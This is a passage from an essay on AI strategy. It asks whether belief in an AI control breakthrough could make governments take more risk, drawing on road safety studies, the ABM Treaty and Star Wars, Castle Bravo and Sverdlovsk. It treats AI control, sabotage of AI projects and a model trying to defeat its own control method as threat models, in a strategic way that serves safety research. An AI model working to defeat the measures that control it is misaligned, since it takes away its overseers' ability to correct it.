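Not everyone who took these risks believed in the protection. Mortgage lenders who sold their loans onward had little reason to care whether borrowers repaid them, and the rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose securities they rated. But many insiders seem to have been sincere. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the personal home purchases of 400 managers in mortgage securities and found little sign that they expected the crash. An alignment claim could combine poor incentives with mistaken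 belief, if the company making it profits from approval and also believes what it tells the government.

### Would a state compensate?

Hedlund, an injury-prevention researcher, argued in a 2000 lecture that people adjust to a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to take more risk, and they are free to change their behaviour. These conditions help explain why drivers respond more to brakes than to seat belts. They are rules of thumb rather than a tested formula, but each can be applied to a government with an apparent solution to AI control.

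A perceived breakthrough is, by definition, one that the government has noticed. Evans found no case in which drivers measurably responded to a change they could not see, such as beams hidden inside car doors. By analogy, a single announced result in alignment might change policy when a long run of small improvements did not, even if the small improvements had done more for safety. How researchers and companies present a result could therefore matter as much as its technical value.

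Whether the result would affect the government's choices is less certain. Evans and others find that drivers react most to measures that change how the car handles or how likely a crash is, and much less to those that only limit injury. A control method falls in the first group. Officials would see the AI obeying them every day, much as drivers feel good brakes working. Plans for shutting down or containing an escaped AI are more like airbags, and should do less to encourage a government to take risks. This argument assumes that the government already feared losing control.

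States have a clearer motive to take more risk, since a state has far more to gain from a decisive strategic advantage than a taxi driver has from a faster trip. NASCAR drivers also race for prizes, and they still kept most of their extra safety. But a driver in a 10 percent safer car still has good reason to avoid a crash, whereas a government that believes its AI is controllable may think hardly any danger remains.

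The last condition, freedom to change behaviour, depends most on other states. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes and his colleagues suggest that people restore their old level of risk only where their own actions can cancel the safety gain. Some behaviours in their driving simulator more than cancelled it. Governments have no equivalent of traffic police, but a government may still be constrained by a rival able to sabotage its data centres, a legislature that controls its budget, or a limited supply of chips.

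### Where the comparison breaks down

The road studies measure averages over thousands or millions of choices. A state would make one or a few large choices, and a 20 percent offset means little for a government that either starts an intelligence recursion or does not. A state already in a race makes more gradual choices, such as how long to test a system or how much computing power to spend on safety, so partial compensation is a more reasonable guess there. A state that has been holding back is more like the non-smoker who takes up the imaginary cigarette.

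Studies that count pedestrian deaths also don't measure anything like deterrence. Pedestrians can do little about a reckless driver, but a state's rivals can threaten to sabotage its AI project before it harms them.

The most serious difference between road safety and AI deterrence may be that deterrence lacks feedback. Drivers who misjudge a new measure soon learn from minor crashes, their own or other people's. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, people drove so cautiously that insurance claims fell by 40 percent. Claims returned to normal after six weeks, and deaths within about two years, as drivers learned from experience that they had overestimated the danger. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, people stay wrong about a risk only if they consistently misjudge it.

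A government might consistently misjudge how well AI control methods work. A method that works on today's systems produces months of reassuring results, even if it would fail on a much more capable system. The first clear evidence of that failure could be a catastrophe. Mortgage securities followed a similar pattern. Years of low defaults made the risk models look accurate, and then the losses came all at once. Investors could still count those losses and rewrite the rules afterwards, which may not be possible after an AI catastrophe.

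### Whether safety research can make things worse

Some people in AI safety argue more broadly that technical safety research can raise total risk. In one version of this argument, risk compensation outweighs the added protection.

A second version of the argument applies even if nobody feels safer. Suppose researchers invent safeguards that take time and computing power, and no law requires them. Cautious companies adopt the safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them and pull ahead. The leaders attract more investment and use their stronger AI to improve the next model, so a small gap grows. The company that reaches superintelligence first is then more likely to be a reckless one than if the safeguards had never existed. The proposed remedy is to make the safeguards compulsory, which would remove the advantage of skipping them. The argument assumes that safety slows development,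 which is the safety-performance tradeoff in the race models, and that the slowdown is large enough to outweigh luck, talent and money. Its supporters treat the first assumption as the weaker one.

*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an early 2025 post from the company AE Studio, disputes that assumption. For decades people saw solar power as a costly sacrifice, but its price fell from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and buyers now often choose it on cost alone. AE Studio thinks alignment could do the same. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Alignment researchers developed the method to make models less harmful, and the leading companies use it because it makes better products. The post lists ten more recent techniques, such as training a model to criticise wrong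 answers, that improved accuracy or reduced cost. If safety pays for itself, reckless companies will adopt it too, and governments need only subsidise the early research.

This is a good answer to the argument about reckless companies pulling ahead, but a much weaker one to risk compensation, because a method that makes AI both more useful and apparently safer gives a government two reasons to move faster. Solar power stays clean when people use more of it, but the post concedes in a footnote that more capable AI systems create new alignment problems, and that its techniques are very unlikely to be enough for superintelligence. A commenter also objected that companies could collect safety subsidies for ordinary work on capabilities. Most of the ten techniques show that a model gives better answers, not that people could still control it if it were far more capable than they are.

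Most road safety measures left people safer even after they adjusted their behavior, so the road evidence does not support the broadest form of the claim about risk compensation. It supports a narrower worry about measures that look stronger than they are. Cruise control that could not detect a stationary queue and top-rated mortgage securities both did well in ordinary conditions, and that record persuaded people to rely on them in conditions nobody had tested.

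## Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Missile defence is the closest historical case of a state hoping to escape a danger that had kept it cautious. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable: each could badly hurt the other, and neither could prevent it. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming warheads, seemed to offer a way out. Both governments worked on them in the 1960s, then agreed in the 1972 ABM Treaty to build almost none. In 1983 President Reagan came to believe that new technology could provide a real shield. It never did, so the Soviet reaction is useful evidence of how a rival responds to the belief in a breakthrough.

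### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Suppose two hostile states have 1,000 warheads each, and one of them builds a shield that can stop 100. If its rival strikes first with all its warheads, 900 get through. But if the state with the shield strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to retaliate with, and the shield can stop them all. The shield therefore protects its owner far better if the owner strikes first.

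The rival has reason to worry even if it thinks an attack is unlikely. Before the shield, it could lose 90 percent of its 1,000 warheads and still land 100. If each of the shield's 100 interceptors stops one warhead, the rival now needs 200 to survive an attack, which means starting with 2,000. It therefore has a reason to build 1,000 more warheads, or to hide its missiles better so that more of them survive. In a crisis, it might also be tempted to fire before its missiles are destroyed.

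Both superpowers reasoned this way. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, which is based on Soviet documents, quotes a 1983 American intelligence estimate that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full American attack, but would see considerable value in them against a retaliation already weakened by a Soviet strike. Moscow suspected that American defences would be valuable in the same way.

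### McNamara's arithmetic

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, thought the United States could deter an attack only if it could destroy the attacker's society after absorbing a surprise first strike. He called this ability "assured destruction". In his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) he said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population. He believed the Soviet Union wanted the same ability and would act to restore it if American missile defences took it away.

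He had quantified this in late 1966, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* about Nike-X, the Army's proposed ABM system. The table gives his estimates of American deaths in 1976 if the United States struck first and the Soviet Union retaliated. He thought this case would determine how Moscow responded.

| American defence | Estimated cost | Deaths if Moscow does not react to the shield | Deaths if Moscow does react |
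|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80 million | |
| Whole country lightly, plus 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 75 million |
| Whole country lightly, plus 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 5 million | 70 million |

In the last column, the Soviet Union reacts by adding 200 mobile missiles against the smaller system and 650 against the larger one. McNamara warned that the estimates were very sensitive to small changes in the attack. He also expected the actual cost to reach about $40 billion over ten years, because people in undefended cities would demand protection too. He considered it a "virtual certainty" that the Soviet Union would act to preserve its deterrent, and the United States would then have gained very little for its money.

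The cost to Moscow of offsetting American missile defences depended on how many deaths it thought it had to threaten. If 22 million was enough, it could offset every $4 of American defence by spending $1. At 44 million the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviet Union would have to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. The case against missile defence therefore depended partly on a judgement about Soviet psychology.

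McNamara also doubted that the system would work. The Army planned about a hundred test shots, but these could not show how the system would cope with a large, sophisticated attack. Decoys might fool its radars, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere might blind them. The Army had proposed an earlier design in 1959, at a cost of $13 billion or more. If the government had built it then, most of it would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

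McNamara's own department was meanwhile reacting to a possible Soviet missile defence just as he expected Moscow to react to an American one. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow and a second system, called Tallinn, which American intelligence agencies disagreed about and which turned out to be for use against aircraft. As a hedge, the Pentagon decided to fit each of its new Minuteman III missiles with three warheads that could hit separate targets. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) could overwhelm a defence. They also made a first strike more attractive, because one missile could now destroy several enemy missiles in their silos. In McNamara's worst-case forecast, Soviet MIRVs and better accuracy could cut the number of Minuteman missiles surviving an attack from 710 in 1970 to 90 in 1974.

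The 1972 ABM Treaty removed most of the reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept them and the Soviet Union soon deployed its own. If AI rivals behave similarly, a claimed breakthrough could prompt countermeasures that continue after the claim is discredited.

### Glassboro and the treaty

Over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara tried to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that missile defences should be limited. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), this was the first time the United States had explained to Soviet leaders why such limits mattered. Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* records that Kosygin blamed world tension on offensive weapons and was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called them cheaper than defences. He was willing to discuss limits only if they covered both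 offensive and defensive weapons.

A British record of his views (National Security Archive, 1967) suggests that he had understood the argument and disagreed with it. He accepted that one side's defences stimulated the other's offence, but he thought nuclear war would be "neutralized" if every country perfected its defences. In another conversation with the British, also held by the National Security Archive, he called the American attitude "obscurantism and misanthropy" and asked what kind of philosophy looked for the cheapest way of killing people.

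Kosygin sincerely saw missile defence as protection. A government with a new way to control its AI would probably see that method the same way, and might be puzzled or offended when a rival treated it as a threat.

Washington did not act consistently on the argument either. In a September 1967 speech, McNamara argued that a heavy ABM system would only lead the Soviet Union to build more missiles, but he also announced a light one to defend against China. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* notes that he insisted an agreement with Moscow was still just as urgent. Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the affair. The 1966 memorandum may partly explain it. In it, McNamara estimated that a light defence could cut American deaths from an attack by 25 Chinese missiles from 5 million to zero. He also expected most Americans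 to want a shield simply because the Soviet Union was building one.

The two governments finally signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The text, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), contains these main limits:

- Neither side could defend its whole territory or lay the groundwork for doing so.
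- Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each.
- Neither could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.
- Each would check the other by its own means, such as satellites, and would not interfere with the other's checking.
- Either could withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

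A 1974 protocol cut each country's allowance to one missile defence site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept one at a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American site has been inactive since 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1974).

The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to remain vulnerable, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed it when neither had a shield that could stop a large attack. It would be much harder for a government to give up a defence it believed would work.

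### The Strategic Defense Initiative as a perceived breakthrough

President Ronald Reagan tested the treaty with a belief of that kind. On 23 March 1983 he announced a research programme, soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) and nicknamed Star Wars, which he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says the announcement hit Washington and Moscow "like 10,000 volts". In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan acknowledged that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he disliked depending on it and wanted to replace it.

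Recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. The most ambitious of these weapons was the X-ray laser, which the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California was developing. It would use a nuclear explosion in space to drive intense beams of X-rays at Soviet missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed the device. Livermore's scientists had detected X-ray lasing in an underground nuclear test, and nobody seriously disputed this result. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, reported that it was still uncertain how intense the beams could be (GAO 1986).

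Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory, was less cautious. In December 1983 he wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. A year later he told the arms negotiator Paul Nitze that a more advanced version the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the whole Soviet land-based missile force. That version, Super-Excalibur, was still mostly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test.

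Roy Woodruff, who ran the laboratory's weapons programme, considered such statements "overly optimistic and technically incorrect". He drafted a letter to Keyworth that changed "quantitative" to "qualitative" and said that the laser was not ready for engineering. He drafted another to Nitze that called the chance of ever building something like the desk-sized weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he send neither, so he didn't. Woodruff made his case to both men in person, including two hours with Nitze, but he never reached the national security adviser or the head of the CIA, who had heard similar claims. He resigned from his post in October 1985.

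The evidence for Woodruff's account is mixed. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) compared the statements by Teller that Woodruff objected to with what the laboratory's official channel had told the government, and found that the official channel, including Woodruff, had said similar things. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Livermore scientists disagreed about whether Teller's claims were accurate, and the officials who received them said they had not been misled. But GAO used the official channel as its standard and did not check whether either side was right. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), a congressman called the report inaccurate and biased and asked GAO to retract it, and GAO refused.

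GAO found that the whole laboratory was optimistic, which is in some ways more worrying than one scientist exaggerating. The laboratory's forecasts assumed funding that never arrived, and its boldest claims carried qualifiers such as "in principle" that a busy official could easily overlook. Some of the test results that a Livermore scientist presented to the CIA in April 1985 were wrong, and the laboratory corrected them that summer. Reagan's speech came before all the letters, so none of this caused it, but the overstatement helped to sustain the belief behind the speech. Overstatement continued after the X-ray laser lost its importance. GAO found that the SDI office had misdescribed results in four of seven interceptor tests between 1990 and 1992, according to Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman*.

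In a speech in February 1985, Nitze proposed two criteria for judging such claims. He said the United States should deploy a defence only if the defence could survive a direct attack and was "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that additional defences had to cost less than the additional missiles needed to overcome them. These became known as the Nitze criteria. By McNamara's estimates, Nike-X would have met the second criterion only if Soviet leaders thought they had to threaten more than 44 million American deaths.

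### Reykjavik

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons. The Americans' last offer was for both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted, as the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986) shows. Gorbachev insisted that the work stay in the laboratory for those ten years. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, the Soviets feared that tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there, and Reagan thought Congress would not pay for research under such limits.

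Reagan had offered to share SDI technology once it worked. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even share milking machines. His disbelief was reasonable, because the system did not yet exist and later presidents would have to keep the promise. A promise to share an alignment method would meet the same doubt. Reagan also described SDI as insurance, and afterwards told reporters that it would be "the guarantee against cheating" (remarks reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media).

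Reagan and Gorbachev gave up a historic agreement over a missile shield that nobody could build. Belief in the breakthrough was the immediate obstacle, but a settlement might have failed anyway. Documents in the National Security Archive show that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's wording on research by 30 October, and that the American military then opposed abolishing ballistic missiles. By the end of the century the United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI without producing a working system, according to the introduction to an online edition of Reagan's *Address to the Nation on Defense and National Security* (1983).

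### How the Soviet Union responded

Some historians think SDI helped win the Cold War by confronting Moscow with a technological race it could not afford. Others think the Soviet Union changed for internal reasons and that SDI made little difference or hindered the change. Podvig's evidence mostly supports the second view. It comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

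Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to deny them the ability to retaliate. A government commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov was more sceptical, concluding that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Yet in July 1985 the leadership approved two large research programmes covering missile defence and weapons in space. Podvig attributes this largely to the Soviet defence industry, which used SDI to win support for projects that mostly existed already. Political leaders worried about the effect on stability but had no alternative plan.

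One of these projects was Skif, a laser meant to destroy satellites. In 1985 the government ordered an early test flight of a mock-up. By early 1987 the leadership saw that testing weapons in space would undermine its argument against SDI, and officials cancelled the weapons experiments planned for the flight. The launch went ahead that May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and work on the project stopped within months.

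After Reykjavik, Moscow turned to cheaper countermeasures. Engineers proposed missiles that burned out faster, spun to spread a laser's heat, or split into several stages early in flight to multiply the targets. Other plans called for attacking the American satellites directly. The government approved these programmes in mid-1987 but never carried out most of them. Podvig thinks the programmes gave it enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI and sign that year's treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles.

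Podvig also finds that the Soviet response to SDI added little to military spending, which weakens the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union. His evidence is better on weapons programmes than on Gorbachev's private reasoning, so it does not rule out that SDI made Gorbachev more eager for reform. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, believes the programme played some role in ending the Cold War. His research, described in the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, found a history of deception and misunderstanding around the Reykjavik summit.

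The most important finding for AI deterrence seems to be that the Soviet leadership stopped treating SDI as an obstacle to agreement once it was confident that it could defeat a shield cheaply. Doubts about whether the technology worked had not been enough to prevent the buildup approved in 1985.

### From withdrawal to Golden Dome

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, arguing that it prevented defences against terrorists and hostile smaller states. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and construction of a test site in Alaska began within days, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The two countries signed a new treaty reducing their deployed warheads just before the withdrawal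 took effect.

Russia reacted more strongly in the longer term. In February 2004 it tested a gliding warhead, which manoeuvres through the atmosphere to evade interceptors, and presented it as an answer to American missile defence. Podvig traces the warhead to Albatros, a project that Soviet engineers began in 1987 to defeat SDI. Putin unveiled the warhead in March 2018, along with a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and described the new weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. The warhead entered service in 2019 under the name Avangard.

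The American system at that time was far too small to justify them by itself. It had 44 long-range interceptors, while Russia could deploy 1,550 strategic warheads under the New START treaty. If an American strike destroyed 90 percent of those warheads and every interceptor then hit its target, 111 would still get through. Putin's explanation makes more sense if he feared what the system might become, although Russia's weapons designers, like their Soviet predecessors, also had projects to promote.

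Golden Dome has given more reason for that fear. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile shield against attacks by major powers as well as smaller ones, including space-based interceptors, which the ABM Treaty would have banned. That May he put the cost at about $175 billion and promised that the system would be operating before his term ended in January 2029. Weeks before he announced those details, Russia and China jointly called the plan "deeply destabilizing", objecting to a defence that had not yet been built, as the Soviet Union had done in 1983.

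### How far the analogy reaches

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the ABM Treaty to argue for keeping AI projects open to sabotage under MAIM. They treat a data centre hardened against attack as the equivalent of a missile shield. They think burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it exposed to hackers and insiders. But they warn that even rumours of such a project could alarm rivals, and they recommend formal understandings not to attempt it.

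Whether hardening a data centre would be destabilising depends on what it runs. In nuclear strategy, protecting cities threatens a rival's ability to retaliate, while protecting missile silos can make both sides safer because neither gains much by striking first. McNamara estimated that a light defence could raise the number of Minuteman missiles surviving a Soviet attack from about 470 to 730, and the ABM Treaty allowed each side to defend one missile field. Frelinger and Mueller's proposal to make the American AI industry harder to destroy treats data centres like silos. The comparison fits a data centre running ordinary military and civilian systems, but one running an intelligence recursion is more like a factory about to produce a first-strike weapon. Protecting it would give rivals a reason to attack before the protection was complete.

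*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, does not apply the ABM Treaty to alignment, but the treaty's reasoning can be extended to it. A state that fears losing control of its own AI has a vulnerability that discourages it from rushing development, and an alignment breakthrough seems to remove that vulnerability. As with SDI, a rival may respond to what the leading state believes, regardless of what the technology can do.

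The analogy is weaker in one crucial respect, because a missile shield protects a state from its rival, whereas alignment protects a state from its own AI system. After an alignment breakthrough, the rival can still hack or bomb the leader's data centres, but it has to rely on that threat much more, as in the earlier payoff example. It might respond by preparing more sabotage, much as the Soviet Union prepared countermeasures to SDI.

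An alignment breakthrough also benefits the rival, because a controllable AI is less likely to kill the rival's people by accident. An American missile shield offered the Soviet Union no such benefit. An alignment version of the ABM Treaty would therefore be a bad idea, since states would be promising to keep their AI systems unsafe. The treaty is a better precedent for limiting the sprint itself and any fortification that would protect it from interference.

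Missile defence tests are also easier to observe than alignment research, because interceptors fly against real targets and rivals can watch from satellites. The dispute at Reykjavik was about where to draw the line between the laboratory and space, because tests in space were both important and visible. Alignment research has no such line, since most of it happens inside computers. The two fields differ less in what their tests can prove. Tests on today's AI systems cannot reproduce a superintelligence, just as McNamara's hundred shots could not have reproduced a full Soviet attack. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and doubt that the problem of controlling a recursion can be solved once, because each new generation of AI could bring new dangers.

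The Nitze criteria could still be useful if adapted. A control method would have to keep working when somebody, possibly the AI itself, was trying to defeat it. Extending it to a more capable system would also have to be cheaper and faster than building that system. A method that worked well on the current generation but took years to adapt to the next would fail the second test.

The aftermath of a perceived AI breakthrough would probably be less calm than that of SDI. The Soviet government had years to study the claims made for SDI, and its own experts told it that no weapon was likely before 2000. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a recursion could compress a decade of AI progress into a year. A rival would then have to rely on the countermeasures it already had, mainly sabotage. If it trusted them, it might tolerate the leader's confidence, as Moscow eventually tolerated SDI. The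 danger would be greatest if the leader believed it could control its AI and was also hardening its data centres, because the rival would expect a sprint and think it was losing its chance to stop one.

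## Castle Bravo, Sverdlovsk and overconfidence in weapons programmes

Nobody relied on Reagan's missile shield, so the mistaken belief in it did no direct physical harm. Other weapons programmes misjudged dangers they were already handling, and people died. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb two and a half times as powerful as they expected. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax over part of the city, which had 1.2 million people. Both governments continued their programmes afterwards. Manhattan Project physicists, by contrast, calculated whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air before they exploded one.

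### Fifteen megatons instead of six

The United States was in a hurry when it tested Castle Bravo on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its first large thermonuclear device, Mike, had worked in 1952, but it weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller device that a bomber could carry. The official history, *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), records that the American government then set up an emergency programme to produce a usable hydrogen bomb as soon as possible. Some scientists, senators and generals thought the future of the free world might depend on Bravo.

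The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses readily with deuterium. Lithium-6 was scarce, so it made up only 40 percent of Bravo's lithium, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute very little. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7, producing tritium and releasing another neutron. The extra tritium produced more fusion, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

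The Castle Bravo designers' best guess was 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8. The bomb produced 15, about 1,000 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. The designers' range covered only their uncertainty about the reactions in their calculation, and they had left one out.

### A forecast that left out most of the cloud

The underestimated yield is the famous mistake, but a separate error in the fallout forecast probably did as much to harm the islanders. The forecasters expected the cloud to reach the stratosphere even at the predicted yield, so they would have been wrong about what happened to debris there regardless of the yield error.

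| | What the planners assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | About 6 megatons, at most 8 | 15 megatons |
| Source of dangerous fallout | A column 15 miles wide, reaching up to the stratosphere | Mainly a cloud up to about 100 miles wide, spread out in the stratosphere |
| Debris in the stratosphere | Stays up until it is too weak and scattered to matter | Large grains fell within hours |
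| Inhabited atolls | Outside the area of harmful fallout | The Navy had to evacuate three of them |

Castle Bravo's planners had built in safety margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours after the explosion instead of the usual 6, included grains as small as 0.07 millimetres instead of 0.1, and widened the danger sector by 5 degrees on each side. Including the smaller grains alone doubled the exclusion area. But all these margins enlarged quantities already in the model, which assumed that nothing dangerous would fall from the stratosphere.

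The explosion sucked up about ten million tons of pulverised coral. Within five hours potentially lethal fallout began to reach the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, and dangerous amounts kept falling for another 12 hours. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders and call Bravo the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. The Navy evacuated the people of Rongelap about two days after the explosion. They suffered burns and hair loss, and many later developed thyroid disease.

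Fallout also covered a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, which was outside the zone that ships had been warned to avoid. All 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

### The quiet test that came before

The fallout error came from a reassuring interpretation of the 10.4-megaton Mike test in 1952. Scientists could account for only about 5 percent of the debris, and planners concluded that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. Much of it may have come down in the ocean, where hardly anyone was measuring. Scientists did not use the sea surface to map fallout until two months after Bravo.

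Because Mike had seemed harmless, planners decided to drop a precaution. Their 1953 policy for the Castle tests was that "every effort should be made to eliminate the necessity for evacuation of native populations". They thought the earlier worries about distant islands had been unrealistic, and they also had smaller budgets. This is risk compensation in a weapons programme. In some ways it is a closer parallel to a false alignment breakthrough than the X-ray laser is, because the reassuring evidence came from a real, successful test.

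The task force resisted some of the pressure to relax its safety rules. Its staff weather officer, Commander Elbert Pate, wanted to give less weight to a rule that winds must blow the cloud away from inhabited islands, arguing that the stratosphere would hold the debris. His superiors kept the rule because nobody had proved this. But their forecast treated stratospheric debris as harmless.

Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, came close to the truth. In July 1953 he wrote a letter that rightly attacked Pate's theory that large explosions could set off typhoons. In the same letter he reported possible fallout from the stratospheric part of Mike's cloud. The planners reasoned that such particles would take more than 12 hours to come down and would be harmless by then, so they treated the matter as having no practical importance.

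The warnings before Castle Bravo were less clear than they can look in hindsight. After the accident an Air Force officer, Norair Lulejian, claimed that a simple extrapolation from a Nevada test would have shown the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet point out that a Navy laboratory had made that extrapolation months earlier, scaling up from 1.1 kilotons, and had placed the inhabited atolls well outside the hazardous area. Kunkle and Ristvet worked for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and a defence agency, and relied mainly on the task force's records, so they may judge it too leniently. But the Navy calculation supports them on this point.

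### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 patients with high fevers began arriving at hospitals in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. They had anthrax, which usually kills people who inhale its spores unless they get antibiotics quickly. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city. If the agencies were right, the Soviet Union was probably breaking the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which it had signed.

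Western experts disagreed about the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak for more than a decade. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several American colleagues found the account plausible, though they wanted more evidence. Russia let them investigate in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team worked from gravestones, interviews with families, a list of people whose relatives were due compensation, and notes that pathologists kept from 42 autopsies.

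The result was *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994), published in the journal Science, which tabulated 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Its case against the meat story rests on several facts that fit together:

- The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients. Of these, 60 lived, worked or attended military classes in a strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city.
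- Sheep and cattle died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
- Airport records show that the wind blew along this line for most of Monday 2 April. It came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of reports during the rest of the month.
- The five who were there only for the classes lived and worked elsewhere. Their classes, held beside Compound 19, began on 2 April.
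- The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

Tainted meat would not explain why the anthrax cases occurred downwind. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped.

They did not establish how. The best-known explanation comes from Kanatjan Alibekov, later Ken Alibek, formerly second in command of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system, and that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre. In his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), a technician leaves a note about the missing filter, the supervisor fails to copy it into the logbook, and the next shift starts the machines. Alibek was repeating what others had told him, and he dated the mistake to the last Friday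 in March, whereas the wind evidence points to the following Monday. His account and his estimate of the possible deaths are both plausible but unconfirmed.

Secrecy made the accident worse. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the Soviet military did not tell local health authorities what had happened. The authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. At least 14 people had died by 10 April, according to the case table, and laboratory tests confirmed anthrax the next day. The city then gave out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but it also burned meat at roadblocks and put up posters warning residents about uninspected meat.

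In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". The head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament still expressed doubt. Meanwhile, the weapons programme had continued unabated until 1992, according to *Anthrax in USSR* (2011), a blog post and a weak source by itself. Alibek's memoir supports this and describes how the government moved anthrax production to a new plant that he ran at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

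### The danger that physicists calculated first

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned a meeting of bomb scientists at Berkeley that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and could spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to discuss it with Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, the leading theorist at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required. Nobody had yet measured how easily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his confidence rested on theory.

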